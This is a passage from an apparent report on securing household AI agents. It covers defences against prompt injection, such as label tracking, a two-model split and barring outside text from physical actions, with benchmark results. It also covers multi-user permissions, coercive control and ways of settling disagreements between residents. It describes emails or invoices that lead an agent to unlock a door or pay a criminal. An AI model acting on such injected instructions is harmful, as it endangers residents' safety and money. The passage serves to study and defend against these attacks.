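Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. When this works, the model remains almost as useful. Gavish reports that such training made attacks on Gemini less successful without making routine use less efficient, but gives no figures.

Training makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. When attackers adapted to the defences of Gemini 2.0, an older model, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Newer models may do better, but a household has no good way to measure the remaining risk. *RAISED* (2026) presents its training method as an addition to access control, not a substitute for it.

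The software developer Simon Willison argues that a single prompt cannot clearly separate the user's instructions from outside text. He proposed dividing the work between two models. One receives the user's request and can use tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a second model that has no tools. If the second adult needs a summary of an email, the model without tools can write it and the other can send it without reading it.

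This makes it much harder for an email to add a step to the plan. However, the first model can't easily handle requests whose next step depends on the text's contents, such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". Even with this division, the package can also contain a false account number.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built an agent called FIDES that hides outside text in this way but can reveal parts of it when a task requires them. With its security checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent, and practical attacks still worked, so hiding text was not enough protection by itself.

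### Tracking labels while the agent works

With its checks switched on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It labels each piece of data and updates the label of the agent's whole context as the model reads. If the agent has read items whose permitted readers are $R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_n$, anything it writes afterwards may go only to

$$R = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \cdots \cap R_n.$$

The context counts as trusted only if every item in it is trusted. Ordinary software compares these labels with a policy before each consequential tool call, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

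Suppose the agent reads a calendar that both adults may see, then a doctor's letter that only the account holder may see. Only the account holder may see both, so if the agent next writes a shopping list for the second adult, the software blocks the list, even if it has nothing to do with the letter. If the agent then reads a stranger's email, the context also becomes untrusted, and the agent can't unlock the door until it starts again with a clean context.

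*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the extreme case, in which everything ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. FIDES reduces the problem by keeping outside text hidden until the agent needs it. A second model can then extract an answer in a fixed format too limited to contain an instruction, such as yes or no, although the answer can still be false. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES, with its checks on, completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o.

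Stricter checks can block far more legitimate tasks. Girrens and Wang's system writes a complete plan before it reads any outside text, then rejects the plan if any data flow in it breaks the policy. This cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 0.0%, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version of the test where later requests reused earlier results, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Many legitimate tasks failed because they used outside data in an important action. The amount of a bill payment, for example, usually comes from someone else's email.

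An agent can ask for approval instead of giving up. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on an agent that runs commands on a computer. The baseline was a permissive system that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office-style tasks, label tracking reduced approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but task completion fell by 7.9 percentage points. On a larger programming benchmark, requests fell by a factor of 22.5 and completion by 9.7 points. In separate tests without approvals, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

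These tests involved files and commands, not homes, but two parts of the design would suit a household agent. The system stores labels with saved files, so an invoice labeled untrusted on Monday would still be untrusted on Tuesday. It also holds back file changes until they pass the check, but blocks unsafe network requests before they leave, because it can't recall them. Unlocking a door is more like a network request, since locking it again doesn't remove someone who has already come in.

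### Barring outside text from physical actions

A simpler rule is that an agent may use outside text as information but never as permission to operate a device. The platform only has to record whether the agent has read such text and which tools have physical effects. If an agent that has read outside text then tries to use one of those tools, the platform can refuse or ask a resident.

Google has used an even blunter limit. Gemini's home extension couldn't perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras, according to a Google help page that Willison quoted in November 2024, so users had to use the Google Home app for those. This protects the door whatever the agent has read, but it also means that a resident with full hands can't ask the agent to unlock it.

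Less drastic limits can also work. SEAGENT stopped every attack in Ji and colleagues' benchmark tests and hardly reduced the number of tasks an agent completed. It can ask the user about a dangerous path between tools instead of blocking it. The benchmark tasks weren't a sample of household requests, but most household requests, such as turning down the heating, should be easier to protect because they rarely require reading a stranger's email.

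A total ban would stop some sensible automations, such as closing the blinds when a weather service forecasts a storm. The household could instead allow named sources to control named devices, depending on how much harm a false message could do. A false forecast that closes the blinds is a nuisance, but Cobb and colleagues found rules that controlled a waffle iron, heaters for cats and a garden irrigation system, which could start a fire or cause damage in freezing weather.

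The defences differ most when an instruction looks legitimate. In the table, "two models" means the strict division, without label checks.

| Situation | Two models | Label tracking | Bar on physical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of an email that tells the agent to unlock the door | The door stays locked | Blocks the unlock or asks | Blocks the unlock or asks |
| The user asks the agent to pay an invoice with a criminal's account number | May pay the criminal | Blocks the payment or asks | May pay the criminal |
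| The user asks the agent to send a stranger whatever information they want | May send private data | Blocks the reply or asks | May send private data |
| The user asks the agent to open the gate at the time in a plumber's email | Can open the gate | Blocks the action or asks | Blocks the action or asks |

The bar has few enough drawbacks to apply to every lock, gate and heater from the start. It doesn't protect payments or messages, which need label tracking even though that stops the agent from completing some tasks. For these, the platform can use a more flexible policy that Kim and colleagues describe, which lets private data go to a new recipient if no untrusted source has influenced the decision. If the account holder asked the agent to send a meter reading to the electricity company, the platform could then allow it without asking for confirmation. If an incoming email prompted the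 agent to send the reading, the platform would ask the account holder first.

### Voices and screens in the room

All label checks depend on knowing where information came from. This is easy for an email, because the mail tool can label everything it returns. It is much harder for a living-room microphone, which picks up residents, visitors and the television together.

For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded acted scenes in a home and asked whether a system should carry out a particular action in each. Of the 17 scored clips, 14 required no action, including clips of television speech, text on screens and conversations between people. The other three contained two genuine commands and a real fall.

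The researchers estimated that simple detectors, which respond to wake words or body positions, would act in all 17 clips, including the 14 where they shouldn't. A model given the video wrongly acted in at most one of those 14, but it also failed to act in the three clips where it should have. Adding a transcript of the speech raised the number of wrong actions to four. With so few clips and fairly small models, the percentages mean little, but no setup handled both kinds of clip well.

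Every model setup missed the fall, so a household shouldn't replace a dedicated fall alarm with an agent that watches a camera. For the front door, the platform can avoid guessing who spoke by asking for confirmation on a resident's phone, which a voice on television can't give.

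## Who else lives with the agent

Asking for confirmation on a resident's phone works only if the platform has that phone on file. In the example home, it has only the account holder's. The second adult, the fifteen-year-old, the lodger and the cleaner can all talk to the agent and are affected by its actions, but none of them can sign in to see what it did or change what it is allowed to do.

*Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices* (2017) describes how one family member usually buys a household device and ties it to their own account, the whole home shares it, and each person gets either complete access or none. Zeng and Roesner's *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019) reports that SmartThings owners had to either make a second person an administrator or give them no account at all. With a household agent, a single login can also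 cover an email account and a bank card.

### What the installer gains

Anyone at home can turn a dial on the wall. If an app replaces the dial, people without the app lose that control, often without anyone intending it. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) lists cases from earlier research, including roommates who set the temperature from an app that others in the home didn't use, and siblings who locked each other's media accounts as a punishment.

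Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, found that the more tech-savvy people in a home could use more of the devices' functions, see more of what devices and people were doing, and restrict everyone else. According to *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024), Geeng and Roesner's study followed these tensions through different phases of a device's life.

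During installation, the account holder chooses the devices, names the rooms and decides whose phone counts as "home". Others in the home may not realise that these are decisions. In daily use, the account holder can turn down the heating from bed, while the lodger has to use the smart speaker in the hall. The account holder's advantage is greatest when something fails. If the hall light goes off at nine, the cause could be a fault, an automation, the agent, or someone with the app in another room. Zeng and Roesner point out that people in the home may have no way to tell which. The account holder can check the history, but everyone else has to ask the account holder, even though the account holder may have caused the problem.

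*We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls the people who add functions to a smart home "pilot users" and the rest "passenger users". Its survey and interviews suggest that this split is common in shared homes. It also found that a smart home reflects its pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their own routines. For example, an account holder who worries about energy bills might set the heating to go off at ten, which suits everyone except a lodger who works late shifts.

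Control over household devices often goes to people who already have more power in the home. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), domestic workers in the UK described both their own homes and the homes where they worked. In many of these households, men managed the devices and permissions, while women were more often the people whose data the devices collected. One participant's father was the only person allowed to manage, delete or share recordings.

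### What people would let each other do

In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people in the United States who should be able to use which capabilities of home devices. The study covered 22 capabilities, each a single thing a device can do, such as ordering goods online or deleting a lock's log. Each participant received one capability at random and said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an eight-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to use it always, sometimes or never. Participants then said which of eight circumstances should affect the decision, such as the time of day, the person's age and who else was at home.

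Participants' answers depended more on the capability than on the device. For a voice assistant, an average of 32.5% would never let the other person play music, while 59.7% would never let them order online. For a smart lock, an average of 25.6% would never let the person answer the door (this question was not asked about children), while 76.8% would never let them delete the lock's log. A single permission for the whole lock could not match both sets of answers, and the bundled permissions of SmartThings apps had the same flaw.

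Access also depended on the participant's relationship with the other person. Averaged over all capabilities, 93.5% would always give a spouse access, and 0.7% would always give it to a neighbour. But closeness wasn't the only factor. Because watching a child is part of a babysitter's job, fewer participants would never let a babysitter watch live video from the home (a third) than would never let a visiting relative do so (57.1%).

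He and colleagues therefore suggest that each rule should combine a capability, a type of person and a context:

$$(\text{unlock front door},\ \text{cleaner},\ \text{Tuesday, 10 to 12}).$$

Default permissions that depend on context are hard to set, because people disagree about what a given context should permit. Some participants would allow more when they were at home, since they could supervise, while others would allow less, since the person could ask them instead.

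The figures for single capabilities are rough. With 425 people spread over 22 capabilities, only about 19 answered for each, so the 5.3% who would always let a teenager order online amount to one person. The differences between capabilities are more reliable, since many were statistically significant despite the small groups. All the situations were hypothetical, and about a fifth of the participants lived alone. Participants also answered as the person in charge. They were asked whether a babysitter should be able to turn off the camera, but not what a babysitter would want to know about it. The survey didn't include a lodger or a cleaner.

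Wrongly refusing someone also causes problems. People who wanted to grant access to a lock's current state called a mistaken refusal a major inconvenience in 63.9% of their answers. Several participants worried about what a refusal would imply, and one wrote, "I would not want my spouse to think I did not trust them." An agent that identifies people by voice will sometimes make this mistake, perhaps when another adult in the household has a cold.

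### A month with better controls

Zeng and Roesner built many of the controls recommended in such surveys and tested them in seven households near Seattle for about a month each, between October 2018 and January 2019. The nineteen participants included couples, roommates and families.

Their phone app gave each person a role (administrator, child or guest) and let administrators choose who could use each device. It could also limit a person to nearby devices, using Bluetooth beacons to estimate which room their phone was in. A restricted person could still use a device if an authorised person was nearby, or could ask a more privileged user for approval on the spot. Whenever a device changed state, the app could notify everyone and show who or what was responsible, if known.

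Most households experimented for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive settings. Only one household, a flat of three roommates, kept any restriction, on their bedroom lights. None of the three tried to switch another's light.

Trust was the most common reason participants gave for not using the controls. Participants also wanted to turn off lights they had left on after going out, which the location limits prevented, and few thought a lamp needed protecting. Some found the controls too much work. One mother wanted her nanny to have access only while in the house, and the researchers changed the app to allow this, but she never got round to adding the nanny. In another family, the mother-in-law didn't install the app and used an Amazon Echo to control the devices, which bypassed every restriction.

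The nanny's case also shows how quickly the settings multiply. The location control originally had three options per device. Setting it separately for each of $n$ people produced $3n$ options, or 15 per device for the five people in the example home. He and colleagues recommend distinguishing capabilities too. Their 22 capabilities and six relationships would give the household $22 \times 6 = 132$ decisions, without accounting for the time of day.

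Zeng and Roesner suggest research into setting such policies in ordinary language, which a household agent could now make possible. The account holder could say "the lodger can use everything except the camera", and the agent could fill in the options. The agent should probably read the options back to the account holder, since "everything" might include the shared card.

The trial is good evidence that cooperative households won't maintain elaborate permissions for lamps. It is much weaker evidence about cards, mailboxes and cameras. Participants mostly chose devices they were comfortable with, and the researchers recruited people who were interested in smart homes and had agreed to take part together.

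An agent may also need explicit limits where people didn't. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) drew on 13 interviews and a survey of 508 people about how connected devices affect relationships at home. As *You Just Assume It Is In There, I Guess* (2022) recounts, the devices lacked good sharing controls, so households relied on social agreements, such as promising not to use a certain feature. The roommates in the trial had a similar agreement about bedroom lights. An agent can't follow such an agreement unless someone tells it. If the second adult says "turn everything off" on the way to bed, the agent may switch off the lodger's reading lamp, even though the second adult would never walk into the back bedroom to do that.

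Zeng and Roesner propose that a system should ask "Are you sure?" before it operates a device in another person's bedroom, or remotely operates one that would affect people in the room. They also suggest that setup should prompt the installer to involve the other occupants and create accounts for them. This would take perhaps half an hour and is easier before the agent has a year of history under one person's login.

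The trial predates household agents by several years. Recent work shows that uneven control has persisted. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), for instance, examines how parents and children in Taiwan differ in their experience of configuring and adjusting energy use at home. But that study can't show whether people would manage permissions more carefully for an agent that can spend money. Testing this would take a trial like Zeng and Roesner's, with an agent in place of the app.

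### Living with someone else's devices

Being an incidental user is common. *I would have to evaluate their objections* (Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups with 21 people and a later survey of 386 adults who were demographically representative of the United States. Of the adults surveyed, 91% had encountered someone else's smart-home devices. Of those who went into other people's homes for work, 63% had seen a device there.

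Participants disliked the presence of a device in only about a fifth of the situations they rated. Those who owned no devices disliked them more often, which suggests that someone who installs a camera may underestimate how much a guest dislikes it.

The survey also asked whether people would turn off or move a device that made someone else uncomfortable.

| Who is uncomfortable | Would | It depends | Would not |
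|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Someone working in the home | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 16% | 55% |

These are stated intentions, so owners may be less accommodating in practice. The order still matters because the people owners are less willing to accommodate often find it harder to object. A partner can usually argue as an equal. A lodger lives with the camera every day but may depend on the account holder for a room. A guest can go home, but a cleaner has to be there to earn the money and may reasonably fear that complaining about a camera will look like having something to hide. One focus-group participant said of incidental users generally that people become suspicious of anyone who voices a privacy concern.

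Teenagers are a different case because their parents have authority over them and a duty to keep them safe. In *Strangers in the Room* (2020), participants who discussed a household with teenagers widely agreed that parents could use smart devices in overly controlling ways. They were much more comfortable with devices that helped elderly relatives live independently.

Few people raise the matter. When the 2021 survey asked participants what they had done to feel more comfortable around devices, only six mentioned talking to the other person. Thirty-three had unplugged, muted or covered something in their own home, but only six had done so at a friend's or relative's. A household therefore probably can't rely on the cleaner to object to the camera. It seems better for the household to raise the subject itself, since 73% of participants said it was very important to learn what data nearby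 devices collect, and the same share wanted a chance to avoid the collection.

Devices without cameras also reveal what people do. In their earlier IFTTT study, Cobb and colleagues found that 162 of the rules participants used, or 22%, were especially likely to run because of something an incidental user did. One rule switched off an entrance light whenever the front door locked. Its purpose was harmless, but IFTTT records each time a rule runs, so the owner could work out when family members came and went. Another participant's rules ran when any of three people's phones, including a sitter's, joined the home Wi-Fi. The information-flow check described earlier passed 53 of the 162 rules because it was designed only to protect the account holder from outsiders.

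Someone who wanted to learn from the IFTTT log when the lodger usually gets in had to open it and look for a pattern. An agent with the same history can answer that question in one sentence, so people may end up using an ordinary record for surveillance out of casual curiosity.

### Coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person dominates another, usually a partner, by monitoring, isolating, threatening or humiliating them. Controlling a home through a single login makes this easier. Zeng and Roesner cite reports of abusers who had total control of a smart home and harassed their partners by operating devices remotely and passing it off as automatic behaviour. For example, an abuser might turn the heating off every night and, when their partner complains, say the system must be faulty.

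An agent could make this easier. The abuser no longer needs to write a rule, because "tell me whenever the front door opens while I'm out" is enough. The agent can gather information from the door, the camera, the shared card and the calendar, which previously meant checking four apps. It also gives the abuser a better excuse, since people expect a language model to do odd things now and then. These are inferences from what agents can do, and they don't show how often abusers use them this way.

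Software can't reliably recognise abuse from the settings. In Zeng and Roesner's trial, a woman gave her husband the "child" role because he had caused confusion by pairing some devices several times. The household seemed friendly and the measure was practical, but a controlling partner who wanted to shut someone out would choose the same setting. Likewise, an alert when the front door opens may reassure the parent of an eight-year-old, but it may also help someone keep an adult trapped at home.

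Openness is usually a good remedy for hidden power, but here it can put someone in danger.

| Arrangement | How it can protect someone | How it can endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the account holder sees the log | A victim who holds the account can keep plans private | An abuser who holds it can watch unseen, and the victim can't prove harassment |
| Everyone sees the whole log | The victim can see who turned off the heating | The abuser can see that the victim asked about trains or a solicitor |
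| Everyone gets a notification when access changes | The victim learns about a new camera or rule | The abuser learns at once that the victim has cut off access |
| Nobody can delete the log | Evidence survives | So does the record of a friend's visit |

The last arrangement is one of the default policies that He and colleagues drew from their survey, in which most participants were thinking about burglars and babysitters. Their other defaults give a spouse access to nearly everything. That can help an abuse victim who would otherwise have no account, but only if neither partner can remove the other's access alone.

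A platform can reduce the danger by separating two kinds of record. Every adult who lives in the home should be able to see actions on shared devices, such as turning off the heating, and the name of the person or automation responsible. Only the adult who asks the agent a question should be able to see that question. The agent should also refuse to report one adult's movements to another unless the adult being tracked has agreed from their own account, and it should periodically remind that adult in private that the agreement is still in force. However, an abuser can force someone to agree, and may take a refusal to share as provocation.

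No set of permissions fixes this. A person who withdraws their location or changes a password may alert the abuser even if the platform sends no notification, because the information stops arriving. Someone planning to leave is safer using a phone and an email account the household's agent has never had access to, and getting advice from a domestic-abuse service before changing anything. Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied homes without abuse and say their app wouldn't protect against a malicious administrator, so their finding that trust makes controls unnecessary shouldn't be applied to homes where people don't trust each other.

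### What the agent remembers about each person

Smart speakers already mixed people's histories together. *Strangers in the Room* notes that Alexa kept a single log of every user's interactions, so even a considerate owner would find it hard to avoid seeing what others had asked. In focus groups for Cobb and colleagues' 2021 study, device owners worried that a guest could ask the speaker about their recent purchases. One participant was afraid that playing her own music would spoil a friend's recommendations.

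An agent's memory can contain conclusions as well as the events a log would record. The agent might infer from a few early alarms and a question about hospital buses that the lodger is having treatment, and store that as a note. The lodger never said so and may not know the note exists. If the second adult then asks whether Thursday would be a good day for a party, the agent might try to help by mentioning the lodger's appointments.

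Information-flow labels could apply to memories as well, with each label listing the people who may know the memory. Something the lodger asked in the back bedroom would be labelled for the lodger only, as would anything the agent inferred from it. The agent could use the memory when answering the lodger but not when answering the second adult. It should also give the second adult the same reply whether or not it has such a memory, since "I can't tell you about the lodger's appointments" reveals that there are some.

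This depends on attaching each memory to the right person, and the speaker's identity was one of the cues that models handled poorly in Jung and colleagues' tests. If the agent stores the teenager's question about contraception under the account holder's name, it exposes the question to the person it should be kept from. The cautious default is to store nothing personal from a voice the agent hasn't confidently identified. The agent would then keep no profile of guests and cleaners, but they would have to repeat themselves on their next visit.

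Residents should be able to read and delete what the agent remembers about them, and to take it with them or erase it when they move out. The lock's log can still be protected, as participants in He and colleagues' study wanted, because it records what happened to a shared door rather than details about a person.

### Who may do, see and change what

The table applies these findings to the example home, with a guest added. It assumes that nobody there is being abused and that every resident has their own sign-in.

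| Person | May do | May see | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Use all shared devices, the shared card and their own email | Actions on shared devices, card purchases and their own requests | Shared settings, but not the second adult's access |
| Second adult | Use all shared devices, the shared card and, if connected, their own email | The same as the account holder, for their own requests | Shared settings, but not the account holder's access |
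| Fifteen-year-old | Use lights, heating, music and the front door, and order goods with an adult's approval | Their own requests and when the camera is recording | Devices in their bedroom and their own memories |
| Lodger | Use lights and heating, and the front door at any hour | Actions on shared devices, their own requests and when the camera is recording | Everything in the back bedroom, including whether it has a microphone, and their own memories |
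| Cleaner | Use lights and heating, and unlock the front door during the weekly visit | Which devices record, and what they collect | Whether the camera is on during the visit |
| Guest | Use lights, heating and music while in the house | Which devices record, and what they collect | Nothing, but the agent stores no memories of them |

Some of these entries follow He and colleagues' results closely. Most of their participants would let a teenager order online only sometimes, and letting anyone at home adjust the lights was among their least controversial defaults. The cleaner's row departs from the results, which suggest that visitors should never control locks or cameras. A cleaner who arrives at an empty house needs to get in. Few cleaners would ask to have the camera turned off, so the household could have it switch off automatically at the start of each visit. The survey didn't cover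 lodgers, so the lodger's row is a judgement, based on treating the back bedroom as the lodger's home.

Neither adult alone can remove the other from the agent. This will be awkward if they separate, so each needs a way to disconnect their own email, card and phone without the other's approval. The table matters less for essentials if light switches, the thermostat and the door also work by hand, even for people the agent doesn't recognise.

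The household will need to revise the table. *You Just Assume It Is In There, I Guess* describes interviews with 23 parents in the United States and Canada, who reconsidered the risks of their devices when their children began to use them and again as the children grew. The fifteen-year-old will be an adult in three years, and reviewing the table on each birthday would be a simple way to keep it current.

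All of this requires the agent to link every request to a person and the platform to check that person's permissions before it runs a tool. Otherwise, the agent will give the same access to everyone who speaks to it, as the Echo did in Zeng and Roesner's trial. When the agent can't tell who is speaking, the platform can apply the guest's permissions. The second adult may then occasionally have to confirm an order by phone, but a visitor who sounds like the second adult won't be able to charge the card just by asking.

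## Settling disagreements between residents

Permissions determine who may change the heating, but they don't settle disagreements between residents who all have permission. In the example home, both adults, the teenager and the lodger may all adjust the one thermostat in the hall.

Most disagreements appear in the device's history as a setting that goes up, then down, then up again, but their causes differ. Two rules can contradict each other, even if the same person wrote both. Two people can want different settings while accepting that each has a say. Or they can disagree about who has a say at all, for instance if the account holder thinks a lodger shouldn't touch the thermostat. Software can find contradictory rules by itself, and it can reconcile competing wishes once the household has chosen a method. It can't settle who has a say, because every method starts from a list of the people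 whose wishes count.

### Finding rules that contradict each other

Suppose one rule keeps the living-room air conditioner on while the room is above 26 degrees, and another keeps it off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. to save energy. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, use a similar pair as their standard example of a direct contradiction. Software can detect it by comparing the two rules:

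1. Both rules set the same property of the same device, the air conditioner's power.
2. They set it to different values, on and off.
3. Both can apply at once, for example at 11 p.m. on a hot night.

If rule $i$ sets property $s_i$ to value $v_i$ under condition $c_i$, the rules conflict when

$$s_1 = s_2, \quad v_1 \neq v_2, \quad\text{and}\quad c_1 \wedge c_2 \text{ is possible.}$$

Without the last check, software would also flag a harmless pair of rules, such as one that turns a lamp on at dusk and another that turns it off at bedtime. Sometimes one rule's condition falls entirely within the other's, a case that *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) lists separately. For example, if one rule applies above 26 degrees and an opposite one applies above 28, they conflict whenever the room is above 28.

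Other conflicts don't appear in the text of the rules. Marghalani and colleagues describe a robot vacuum that sets off a motion sensor while cleaning the hallway. This triggers a rule that marks the flat as occupied, and a second rule then unlocks the front door although nobody is home. Their system, SHACR, stores the home as a graph of rooms, devices and rules, with links for physical effects such as the vacuum triggering the sensor. A language model uses this graph to find conflicts, explain them and propose repairs, which a person has to approve.

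The researchers tested SHACR on 203 rules across 70 apartments. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed conflicts, was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the same model without the graph. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised SHACR's score to 0.95. An ordinary home's graph would probably have more gaps than the one in this controlled test. If the graph doesn't record which smart plug powers the camera, SHACR can't predict that turning off the plug will disable the camera.

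One way to repair the air-conditioner rules is to pause the cooling rule from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Another is to make an exception to the night rule whenever the room is above 26 degrees. If a different adult wrote each rule, the conflict is a disagreement between two people, and the software needs some way to choose a repair.

### Ways of choosing one temperature

When residents give conflicting commands, smart-home devices usually follow the latest one by default. *Who's Controlling My Device?* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2022) found that smart-home platforms carried out any authorised user's command without checking with the others. Of the 72 people surveyed, 89% had needed to revisit a device's settings because someone else in the household had changed them.

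*Integration of Large Language Models into Control Systems for Shared Appliances* (Montet, Löwenmark and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 agent that controlled a simulated boiler for three invented residents, who preferred 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The agent could look up these preferences, but it followed the latest request unless that was absurd, such as 42 degrees. It also accepted settings far too cold for a house. The software gave the model only the last two messages when it wrote its answer, so it had little chance to weigh one resident's wishes against another's. The experiment is too old to show how well current models mediate, but any agent that receives only the current request will have the same difficulty.

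Suppose the lodger wants 18 degrees, the second adult 21 and the account holder 22, and the teenager doesn't mind.

| Method | Setting | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Latest command | Whatever the last person asked for | Rewards persistence |
| Fixed rank, account holder first | 22 | The others get their way only if the account holder doesn't care |
| Average | 20.3 | Rewards exaggeration |
| Median, the middle wish | 21 | Makes no concession to the lodger |
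| Midpoint between the extremes | 20 | Rewards exaggeration even more |
| Veto on any change | The present setting | Favours whoever likes the present setting |
| Taking turns | 18, 21 and 22 on successive evenings | Someone is uncomfortable every evening |
| Asking the people | Whatever they agree on | Takes time and favours the better arguer |

The midpoint, 20 degrees, minimises the largest gap, so nobody is more than two degrees from what they want. The median, 21 degrees, minimises the sum of the gaps, which is four degrees compared with five at the midpoint, but it makes the room three degrees too warm for the lodger. The average minimises the sum of the squared gaps, so it is a compromise between the two.

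All three formulas treat a degree too warm as just as bad as a degree too cold. Montet and colleagues ask whether it is worse to sweat or to freeze, and whether putting on a jacket is easier than dressing for the heat. Each household has to answer these questions itself. If someone is ill and needs the house to be at least 19 degrees, setting a fixed minimum is safer than voting on the temperature.

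### Why the median discourages exaggeration

Suppose the lodger wants 18 degrees but claims to want 15. The average falls from 20.3 to 19.3, closer to the lodger's real preference, and the midpoint falls to 18.5. The account holder can retaliate by claiming to want 25, which brings the average back to 20.3 and leaves the agent with false information about two people.

The median stays at 21 throughout. The lodger can move it only by claiming to want more than 21, which would make the house warmer still. The second adult has no reason to lie either, because the median is already the temperature they want.

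Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a general version of this result. It concerns rules in which each person reports only their favourite value, and it covers those with three properties:

- Nobody can get a result they prefer by giving a false report (the rule is strategy-proof).
- The result depends on the reports and not on who made them (anonymous).
- No other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody (efficient).

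With $n$ people reporting $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, every such rule has the form

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \operatorname{median}(x_1, \ldots, x_n, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}),$$

where $a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}$ are fixed ballots chosen in advance. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, refer to them as phantom voters.

The fixed ballots, two for a household of three, let the household build in a default. If one is at each end of the thermostat's range, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median, 21. If both are at 20, the result is the median of 18, 20, 20, 21 and 22, which is 20. The temperature then moves away from 20 only when all three people want the house warmer or all three want it cooler. A fixed ballot also helps when only two people are home, because two wishes have no middle one. If the adults are home alone and want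 21 and 22, a fixed ballot at 20 makes the result 21.

The theorem assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite temperature and likes the setting less the further it moves from there in either direction. Most heating preferences probably fit, but someone might sleep well at 17 degrees under a thick duvet or at 21 under a thin one, and badly at 19 under either. If preferences can take any form, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a rule with three or more possible outcomes is strategy-proof only if one person always gets their way.

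Jennings and colleagues also cover choices about several settings at once, as long as a person's preference for one setting doesn't depend on the others. Temperature and fan speed don't meet this condition, because a fan makes a warm room more bearable.

A strategy-proof rule can still be unfair over time. While the same three people live in the house and want the same temperatures, the median will leave the lodger three degrees too warm every evening. The household could let the lodger choose on some evenings, or fit a separate control to the back bedroom radiator so that the vote covers only shared rooms. It should also count only one current wish per person, so that someone who asks five times doesn't get five votes.

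### Why a lock needs a default

A door is either locked or unlocked, so averaging residents' preferences doesn't work. If two residents want it unlocked and one wants it locked, the average is "two-thirds unlocked". The median works because, with two options, it is the majority's choice. It is also strategy-proof, since residents have no extreme position to exaggerate.

A majority vote is a poor basis for leaving a door unlocked. Two residents might want it unlocked for an hour while they carry in furniture, and the third might be asleep upstairs. Keeping the door locked would make the two use their keys, while leaving it unlocked could let a burglar in. It is safer to keep the door locked by default and let any resident veto leaving it unlocked.

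This veto is a special case of Moulin's formula. With three residents and two fixed ballots for "locked", there are five ballots, so "unlocked" needs all three residents' votes for a majority.

One adult's veto should apply only to leaving the door unlocked. If it also applied to residents unlocking the door to enter, that adult could lock a lodger out at midnight. People inside must also be able to open the door by hand in case of fire.

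### How Kratos ranks people and negotiates

Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2019) built *KRATOS*, a system for SmartThings homes that combines ranks with negotiation. The owner has priority 0, and larger numbers mean less authority. In their version, both parents have priority 0, other adults 1, guests 2 and children 3. Someone who adds a person can't give them more authority than their own.

People then use a phone app to enter the range of temperatures or times they want for a device, and any restrictions on other people. Kratos compares the ranges and handles conflicts as follows (temperatures are in Fahrenheit).

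| Ranks | Ranges wanted | What Kratos does |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 60–70 and 75–80 | Sets the higher-ranked person's range, 60–70, and notifies both |
| Different | 60–70 and 65–75 | Sets the higher-ranked person's range, 60–70, then asks them to accept 65–70 |
| Equal | 60–70 and 75–80 | Proposes 67–75, roughly the average, and refers the dispute to someone of higher rank if they don't agree |
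| Equal | 60–70 and 65–75 | Sets the shared range, 65–70, and notifies both |

Asking residents for ranges is better than asking for single values, because any overlap shows which settings everyone accepts. However, residents can still gain by exaggerating when the ranges are averaged. If the person who wants 75–80 claims to want 85–90, the proposal rises to roughly 72–80. Also, when the two parents disagree, nobody ranks above them to decide.

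In the evaluation, 43 smart-home users formed 14 groups, chose household roles and entered their policies. Kratos resolved the conflicts in all 219 sets of policies, which the researchers report as a 100% success rate. This means the software always produced a rule it could enforce, but it doesn't show that the participants were satisfied with the rule. Average processing times ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds, so they almost certainly don't include any discussion.

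In a study of Sikder and colleagues' later version, Kratos+, 43 users gave it an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 for qualities such as user-friendliness and effectiveness. The ratings are encouraging, but they don't show whether people who lost a negotiation thought the result was fair.

In the 72-person survey behind Kratos+, three-quarters of participants wanted automatic negotiation when people of equal rank disagreed. When a lower-ranked person's setting conflicts with a higher-ranked person's, 46% would reject the lower-ranked person's setting, while 35% would ask the higher-ranked person to consider accommodating it. Participants ranked babysitters, guests and cleaners lowest. Most participants knew how to set up smart devices, so the survey is weak evidence of what a lodger or a cleaner would accept.

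### How language models serve several people

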